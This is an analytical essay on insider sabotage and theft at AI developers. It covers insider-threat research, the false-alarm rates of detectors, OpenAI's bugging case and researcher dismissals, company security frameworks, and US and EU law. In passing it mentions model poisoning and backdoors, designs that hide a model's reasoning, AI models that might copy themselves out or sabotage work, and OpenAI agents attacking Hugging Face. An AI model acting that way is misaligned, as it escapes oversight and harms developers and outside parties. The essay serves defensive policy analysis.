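The best evidence for concentrating on staff departures is two decades old. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases of computer sabotage at American organisations between 1996 and 2002. The researchers came from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University. They searched news databases, court records and Secret Service investigations for cases in critical infrastructure, which included banks, telecommunications companies and local government. They excluded insiders who mainly wanted money or information.

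For each case, the team worked backwards from the damage to when the insider first thought of causing it. They read investigators' files and interviewed people from 25 companies and 39 police or prosecuting agencies, as well as one of the saboteurs.

Fifty-nine per cent of the insiders had already left the organisation when they attacked it. Of these, almost half had been fired and 38 per cent had resigned. An event or series of events triggered 92 per cent of the attacks. Dismissal was the most common trigger, ahead of disputes with an employer and demotions or transfers. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 per cent of cases.

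A system administrator at a defence manufacturer resented his shrinking role. He moved the software that ran the factory onto a single server and bullied a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for abusing his colleagues, code he had planted deleted the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

Eighty per cent of the saboteurs had drawn attention beforehand through behaviour such as lateness, arguments or poor work. In 31 per cent of cases somebody else, usually a co-worker, knew of the insider's plans or activities. Criminal records would have been less useful, because only 30 per cent of the insiders had ever been arrested.

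Only 43 per cent of the insiders had authorised access at the time of the attack. In 26 per cent of cases the employer had failed to disable a leaver's access, and in 31 per cent it had disabled the insider's access but the insider got in anyway. A third of the insiders used someone else's username and password, and a fifth used an account they had secretly created, so closing a leaver's own account is not enough to keep them out. One employer disabled a fired administrator's account but forgot his remote connection and the system's master password, and he put the system out of action for three days.

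CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* draws on a wider collection of 150 cases, which also included fraud and theft. Its first edition listed twelve practices that, judged in hindsight, would have prevented or detected the harm. CERT drew the practices from these cases, so the cases cannot show how well the practices work elsewhere.

### What known cases cannot show

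Keeney and colleagues could study only saboteurs who had been caught. Ninety per cent of them faced criminal charges, which is unsurprising in a sample drawn largely from court records and news reports. The researchers warn that organisations often hide such incidents, and that the cases they studied may not represent the hidden ones.

Most of the attacks were discovered because a system stopped working or behaved oddly, so the sample would probably not include an employee who quietly weakened a data filter. People who have just lost their jobs may also care less about concealment, so the study may overstate the share of sabotage that former staff commit. Someone who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty would need to keep their job and would have good reason to seem content.

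The study also had no comparison group of honest employees. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of them saboteurs, and that 80 per cent of the saboteurs and 20 per cent of the honest staff are sometimes late, argumentative or bad at their work. Four saboteurs and 999 honest people would then show these warning signs, so about 0.4 per cent of the people showing them would be saboteurs.

Recent prosecutions resemble the older cases, although they too include only people who were caught. In August 2025 an American court sentenced Davis Lu, a software developer, to four years in prison. According to the Justice Department, a reorganisation had reduced his responsibilities, and he wrote code that would lock out his colleagues if his employer disabled his account. When the company dismissed him in 2019, the code locked out thousands of users around the world. The company triggered the code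 by promptly removing his access, so companies also need to look for such code before they dismiss someone.

A government contractor fired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in February 2025. Prosecutors charged them that December, accusing Muneeb of deleting about 96 databases of US government information within hours of the dismissal. Both men had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to hack State Department systems. Many American background checks cover only the past seven years, so by 2023 such a check would have missed those convictions.

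### Five saboteurs among 5,000 staff

Software could combine many warning signs and do much better than a manager who notices only lateness. But like software that detects cloned voices at a help desk, it would be looking for something rare, so most of its alarms would be false.

Take the same company, and suppose that its detector flags 90 per cent of malicious staff and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. It would flag

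5 × 0.90 = 4.5 malicious people, and 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50 honest people.

About 8 per cent of the people flagged (4.5 ÷ 54.5) would be malicious, and the rest would be innocent. These figures are invented, and no company has published reliable ones for its own staff.

An alert of this kind justifies a discreet look at records the company already holds, but not an accusation. If each case took 20 hours, the company would spend more than 1,000 hours on a single round of alerts. It could save time by checking the simplest explanations first, such as a deadline that kept a whole team working at night.

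A second check with the same accuracy would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. On average, both checks would flag about four malicious people and half an honest one, so nearly nine in ten of the people flagged by both would be malicious. Two programs that both react to late-night work would not achieve this, because the same honest people would set off both. The second check should use different evidence, such as a colleague's review of the code the person changed.

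Repeated scans make the unfairness worse. If the detector ran every month and its errors were independent, about 11 per cent of honest staff, or 570 people, would be flagged at least once in a year. A company that let old alerts influence promotions would punish many of these people for nothing. Investigators should record that they have cleared someone, and managers who decide on pay should not see the alert.

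### How OpenAI says it identified a suspect

To work out who had hidden a recorder in its conference room, and where the device came from, OpenAI turned to its own internal AI models. The company announced this on X, according to *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The engineer it identified, Abdulrahman Alfozan, has pleaded not guilty.

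OpenAI has not said whether the models searched messages, door records, video or something else, how many other employees they flagged, or how far staff checked the results. Camera footage also pointed to Alfozan, so it is unclear whether the models found him or only helped staff sort evidence that would have led to him anyway.

According to the FBI's complaint, he had also used an AI productivity agent for about a month, until 16 September, to look up meeting-room calendars and what the rooms were equipped to do. A model could plausibly detect a long run of such questions, but nobody has said this is how OpenAI found him. The questions stopped 12 days before the date OpenAI believes the device was installed. If monitoring software flagged them at the time, no one appears to have acted on the alert.

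Looking for a culprit after an incident is much easier than scanning a whole workforce for bad intentions. Suppose 50 people could have entered the room and one of them planted the device. A detector with the same invented accuracy would have a 90 per cent chance of flagging the culprit and would flag an average of 0.5 innocent people, so a flagged employee would be guilty about 65 per cent of the time. That would justify further investigation but would be poor grounds for dismissal. A single success, announced by the company itself, does not show how often the method flags the wrong person.

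DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) write in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers have drawn the more conventional lesson that AI companies should control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly.

### Privacy, nationality and personality

Software that monitors employees' messages and searches to detect sabotage will also find illnesses, debts, job applications and complaints about the boss. *Fixing Insider Threats* suggests combining computer logs with personnel data such as salary history and performance reviews, but warns that extreme monitoring damages privacy, trust and wellbeing. A hostile insider could also use the combined records to find colleagues who are unhappy or short of money, so access to the records needs the same limits and logging as access to a model.

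Foreign governments recruit insiders, so companies may be tempted to treat nationality as a warning sign. A detector can have the same effect without any rule about nationality. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 employees often call relatives abroad at night, and that the detector treats such calls as suspicious. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of those 500 and about 0.56 per cent of everyone else, its overall false alarm rate is still 1 per cent, but a tenth of the staff receive half of the false alarms. The company would see the imbalance only if it compared the rates for different groups.

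American prosecutors have faced similar criticism. In 2022, the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese espionage, after prosecutors dropped several cases against academics. The official who reviewed the initiative defended the prosecutors' motives but said the campaign had created a harmful perception of bias. Suspicion can also make a company less safe, because an employee who feels distrusted may be afraid to report an approach from a foreign government.

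The evidence for personality screening is weak. The summary of *Fixing Insider Threats* recommends screening applicants for "dark" traits, including self-promotion, emotional coldness and deceitfulness, but the post later says that people can hide such traits during recruitment and calls such screening impractical. The later passage is more convincing. Researchers have found correlations between these traits and deliberate harm, but companies rarely report insider cases, so the known offenders may not be typical. Self-promotion is also so common in job interviews that rejecting people for it would rule out most applicants.

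Monitoring can also discourage dissent. In the CERT study, 58 per cent of the saboteurs had told others about negative feelings, grievances or a wish to cause harm. A programme that treats complaints as a warning sign will also flag employees who say a safety test is inadequate, and their colleagues may learn to keep quiet.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dispute with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company is protecting its secrets or silencing critics. OpenAI dismissed them on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

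The most detailed account comes from a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies it.

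OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the company also spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details.

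The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak's job included talking to METR, the outside evaluator, which had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it with him. The proposal asked AI companies not to adopt designs that would hide a model's reasoning from people. In their open letter, the three said they had talked to board members and senior executives about their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

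Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, but it had not done so. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. If Wang is right, removing her access when she asked would have prevented the incident.

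The disappearing messages are weak evidence. They could have hidden a leak, but Korbak says many people in Silicon Valley use the setting as ordinary security practice. If so, it does little to distinguish leakers from careful employees. The researchers also cannot produce the deleted messages to clear themselves. OpenAI may have stronger evidence, but it says it generally keeps employment matters private.

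On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

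The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to reduce outside scrutiny. On 16 November it signed agreements with the independent assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will have access to internal models and systems. This is evidence against the most extreme version of the researchers' fear.

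However, the agreements limit what assessors can learn from staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi explains that Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. An employee who wants to report a senior manager may still hesitate if the assessors must first involve the company.

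### Whistleblowing, leaking and sabotage

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to stop it. Leaking means passing on confidential information without permission, and a person can do both in one email. A protected reporting channel helps separate the two through rules, set in advance, that state whom staff may contact, what they may disclose, and that the employer will not punish an honest report even if it is mistaken.

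Suppose an engineer discovers that her company skipped half of a safety test. If she tells a board member or outside assessor named in the policy, she is using the reporting channel, and a dated record of her report will protect her in any later leak investigation. If she also sends a journalist the model's secret design, the company can reasonably call that a leak. If she alters the test results to delay the release, she has committed sabotage, and reporting her concern first does not excuse it.

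Confidentiality agreements can stop people from reporting important concerns. In 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for better whistleblower protection, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They said such agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that they gave few details. Outsiders could not tell whether the signatories had little to add or the agreements had silenced them.

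Some safety concerns can't be separated from a company's secrets. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, and said its employees should share information with them. It excluded some categories, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. This gives staff a clearer rule than OpenAI's researchers say they had. But those researchers were worried about a design that hides a model's reasoning, which is a matter of architecture, so the exclusion could cover it. A company could let one or two cleared assessors hear reports on excluded subjects, though it would have to trust them with its most valuable information.

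A channel is also of little use if nobody acts on the reports. According to the House Democrats' letter, two OpenAI employees asked for closer monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face, but executives put release dates first. Sending a board member a copy of the warning would at least have given someone with more authority a chance to step in.

Anonymity offers limited protection in small teams, because if only four people know about a fault, one of them must have reported it. A dishonest employee can also abuse the reporting channel by filing a safety complaint before committing sabotage, so that any later dismissal looks like retaliation. To guard against both problems, a company could have different people handle the complaint and the misconduct case, and require written reasons for any dismissal. An honest employee could then answer the accusation, and a saboteur could not use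 an earlier complaint to get the case dropped.

Reporting channels might prevent some sabotage by giving people another way to pursue a grievance. In the CERT study, 85 per cent of the insiders had a grievance before they attacked, but the study did not test whether handling those grievances better would have stopped them. Someone who believes that a model will kill people may report the concern, see the company release the model anyway, and decide to damage it. Protection from dismissal would not deter that person, so the company would still need a second approver and a log that the person could not edit.

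## What AI developers do and what the law requires

Outsiders can rarely check whether an AI developer requires a second person's approval or keeps logs that its staff can't edit. Most of the evidence comes from documents the companies publish about themselves, from current and former employees, and from hackers who broke in. European and American lawmakers have begun to require some of the company documents.

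### What the companies promise

Anthropic's published position on insiders has broadened. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a security standard meant to prevent the theft of model weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes an earlier company policy that covered ordinary employees but put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope, which would exclude an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service.

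The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy requires security against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against them, including the chief executive. It also mentions RAND's security level 4. Anthropic was recommending more than it did itself, since it conceded in its risk report that month that it had not yet invested enough to stop sophisticated insiders.

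Anthropic also aims to keep comprehensive records of all critical development work and have AI search them for insider threats, according to Blockchain News. Such records would help against tampering as well as theft, because they could show who changed what. Anthropic will grade its own progress towards this goal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) provides for external review of the company's risk reports. Blockchain News says the reviewers will see reports with few or no redactions and criticise them publicly. thezvi quotes softer wording, in which Anthropic would "work towards a practice of" seeking such review.

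OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards for a model that has reached, or will probably reach, the framework's "Critical" level of dangerous capability, even if the company never releases it. This is useful against sabotage because insiders can access a model long before the public can. But *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay that quotes the rule, says the rule's details are vague or missing, so a reader can't tell whether the safeguards limit who may change a model. The essay also warns that some internal models, such as copies with their safeguards removed and models that researchers have trained to misbehave, may never undergo the tests that would trigger the rule.

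Other developers have written mainly about theft. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels, to keep attackers from copying the weights. In its 2025 framework, Meta promises protection against hacking and exfiltration. In its August 2025 framework, xAI promises to prevent theft by motivated non-state attackers. A company could keep any of these promises and still fail to notice one employee altering a model.

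### What OpenAI's staff warned about

Two press reports in autumn 2026 described different sets of ignored warnings at OpenAI. The first, by The New York Times, covered several months and mostly concerned poor monitoring of model tests. Employees had also asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and said the company dismissed their questions or acted too slowly. A spokesman said OpenAI took such concerns seriously but recognised "a need to move faster".

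In a November Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with the matter said OpenAI staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board, some of them before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it for them. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

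Reuters does not report that any employee could change any project's code, which is different from being able to read it. In a complaint more relevant to sabotage, three people said that employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test models, and that OpenAI did not always check the changes for security problems. A saboteur could have weakened a sandbox with an edit that looked like any other employee's.

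OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains no model weights. It says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Its spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, said recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". Both accounts could be accurate, since the complaints are largely about the past and the reply largely about the present. Neither side has published records of who had access to what.

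In August, according to one of Reuters' sources, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. If the figure is right, that was a large commitment, but it does not show what the engineers fixed or whether they made it harder for staff to tamper with models.

OpenAI announced a further "security sprint" in early November, after Reuters asked for comment. Its post, reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, offers outsiders up to $172,000 for exceptional findings. That is about 26 times the $6,500 OpenAI paid Hacktron, a security firm that broke into its systems in July. Higher rewards should attract more people to look for flaws, but they protect much less against an employee who misuses a valid account, because there may be no flaw for an outsider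 to find.

### Whether competition leaves time for security

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. Staff who have to wait for approvals run fewer experiments. Restrictions can also slow safety research, much of which needs wide access to the newest models. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture because it attracts employees and helps produce ideas.

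Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in a 2023 memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. If a rival can take whatever a developer invents, moving faster mostly helps the rival.

An invented example shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and strict security would slow its work by 10 per cent. Over a year it would lose 1.2 months of its lead. If a successful theft would cost it the entire lead, strict security is worth the delay when it reduces the yearly chance of theft by more than

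1.2 ÷ 6 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

A company would therefore stay lax if it put its yearly risk of theft at 10 per cent, but might not if it put the risk at 50 per cent. Nobody outside the companies can say which estimate is more accurate, and the companies may not know either.

The calculation also counts only the developer's own lead. It leaves out harm to others, such as the banks and government agencies that would suffer losses if a saboteur planted a backdoor in a coding assistant they used. It also assumes that only the developer slows down. If the rival also had to slow down by 10 per cent, the developer would lose almost none of its lead, which is a strong argument for setting security requirements by law. The argument is weaker if the rival is in a country with no such law.

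Some evidence suggests that the basic controls are less of a burden than DePue implies. In an older post on securing advanced models, Anthropic recommended granting access for a limited time and only with a colleague's approval, and said even young AI companies without large budgets could manage this. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. So a leading developer can tolerate some delay, although OpenAI paused only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

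*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a compromise in which companies apply the strictest rules first to internal models that are more dangerous than anything they sell. Fewer employees would have to change how they work, and companies could learn how burdensome the rules are before extending them. The essay also recommends that companies survey staff about new controls, since people tend to work around rules that keep them from doing their jobs.

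### How secure developers are now

The same essay, in a version dated June 2026, puts the leading AI companies at roughly RAND's level 3, which should stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders but not a capable state. This rating is a judgement, and the essay does not check the companies against RAND's list. It notes that Anthropic has adopted some level 4 measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run. That restriction would hinder some kinds of tampering, though an insider could still misuse an approved program.

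Later break-ins suggest that level 3 was too high a rating for at least some systems. Hacktron says three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and that they reached OpenAI's shared code. In late October another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked Anthropic and gained access to Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic acknowledged only that some business contacts and basic user account records were exposed. If three researchers can reach OpenAI's shared code, a well-funded criminal group probably could too.

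Neither firm claimed to have reached model weights, which RAND's levels for theft are mainly meant to protect. The weights might therefore be protected at level 3 even if the code around them is not. That would be less reassuring about sabotage than about theft, because a saboteur may need only the code.

Developers also depend on the security of their cloud providers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage covers espionage by teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic rents computing power from such companies, whose employees maintain the machines. An outsider can't judge from Anthropic's own access rules how well it could stop one of those employees from tampering with the hardware.

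### What Europe's code asks of developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the models and the hardware they run on. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Companies that follow that chapter must state which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to withstand. They agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights or might reasonably gain that access. They also agree to check training data for signs of tampering. The code's section on insider threats also covers AI models that might copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. A company may replace a listed measure with another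 that achieves the same aim.

The chapter's main security commitment concerns unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft, so tampering gets less attention. However, the check on training data addresses a danger that most company frameworks leave out. The background checks also cover contractors, and a contractor reportedly supplied the login for Mythos Preview. The European Commission's AI Office oversees the rules. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking their obligations under the Act.

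### American states and a White House accord

California's SB 53 deals with tampering more directly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. Since 1 January 2026, developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and build the largest models have had to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how they secure unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", which covers both sabotage and theft, by insiders or outsiders.

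The requirement has three gaps. It applies only to unreleased weights, so it would not cover an unauthorised edit to a released product's system prompt, like the two at xAI. It sets no minimum standard, so a developer that describes weak controls and follows them may comply. And the law requires a developer to report an unauthorised change to weights as a safety incident only if the change leads to death or injury. A company that caught an employee replacing a checkpoint before anyone was hurt could generally keep the matter private, which is another reason so few cases of sabotage are public.

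In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with California's law. According to Anthropic's summary, the framework explains how the company protects weights and responds to incidents. It also covers "AI sabotage", which here seems to mean sabotage by models rather than by staff. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company with revenue in the billions. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but the legislature removed contractors from that protection before passing it.

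Illinois's SB 315 will add independent audits, so developers there will no longer be the only judges of their compliance. An auditor with access to change logs could pick 50 recent changes to a model and ask who approved each one. The audits will help less if they only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, because a company that promised little about tampering could then pass easily.

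The White House accord of September 2026 has less legal force, although more of the industry's leaders signed it. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it is a voluntary agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could interpret "internal controls" as a second approver for every change to a model's weights or as ordinary corporate compliance, and no court can enforce the stricter reading.

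A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October 2026. In *AI #191*, thezvi called it similar to a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker.

People also disagree about whether governments need to create anything new. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a House subcommittee that securing advanced AI "does not require starting from scratch" and that access controls, monitoring and staged attacks already provide the right foundation. He wanted officials to strengthen existing channels for sharing information about threats. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

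Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies would exchange such information. They also recommend that intelligence agencies stage attacks on developers' systems, that private specialists try to poison models, and that NIST write voluntary guidance on protecting a model throughout its development. Meserole is persuasive about stolen accounts and careless permissions, which most industries face. Banerjee and Aarne are more convincing about poisoned training data, because established security practice cannot reliably detect it.

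### Which crimes a saboteur commits

Impostors are easier to prosecute than insiders. Someone who takes a job under a stolen identity may be guilty of fraud and identity theft before accessing a model, and someone who logs in with a stolen password has no right to use the system. An insider's access was lawful, so prosecutors have to base their case on how the insider used it.

The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In 2021 the Supreme Court interpreted "exceeding access" narrowly. It held that Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant who had searched a police database in return for money, had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his reasons. An engineer who opens training data that her job allows her to access would have the same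 defence.

Another part of the Act makes it a crime to send code or commands that intentionally cause damage "without authorization". This applies even to people who were allowed to use the system, if they were not allowed to do the damage. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, who had deleted backups and other files at a Texas software company before resigning. Thomas argued that deleting files was part of his job, but the court held that his job did not permit him to do that damage. Davis Lu, whose hidden code locked out his former colleagues, was also found guilty of intentionally damaging his employer's computers.

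Banerjee and Aarne call the Act "legally untested" against authorised employees who subvert a model, and its wording suggests why. Thomas and Lu did things that no employer would mistake for normal work, but an engineer in post-training is paid to change how a model behaves. If she added 250 poisoned training examples, prosecutors would have to prove that the new behaviour counted as damage, which the Act defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. That could be difficult because the model might still score as well as before on every ordinary test. They would also have to prove that she intended the damage, and she could say it was a failed experiment. Prosecutors could not charge her with the Act's lesser offences, for reckless or accidental damage, because those apply only to people who had no right to access the computer.

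State law may be more useful, since many AI companies are in California. California's computer-crime statute punishes people who knowingly access a system and alter or destroy data without permission, but exempts acts within the scope of a person's lawful employment. Terry Childs, the engineer who locked San Francisco out of its own network, argued on appeal that the law was meant for outside hackers. The court disagreed in 2013 and upheld his conviction. But his case, too, involved an obvious loss of control, and a hidden change to a model's behaviour would be harder to prove.

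Banerjee and Aarne say the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. The Act covers altering or destroying a trade secret without authorisation as well as copying it, and unpublished weights would probably qualify as trade secrets. Prosecutors must show that the employee intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that she would. That can be difficult, as in the bugging case at OpenAI, where prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that the engineer had acted for a foreign government. A companion offence covers taking trade secrets for someone else's economic benefit, so it would not apply to an employee who acted purely out of spite.

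A model that the armed forces use may have stronger protection. Under a separate federal law, anyone who wilfully damages or contaminates national-defence material to obstruct the country's defence can face up to 20 years in prison. Congress wrote the law with weapons, supplies and factories in mind, and no court appears to have decided whether an AI model's weights count as national-defence material.
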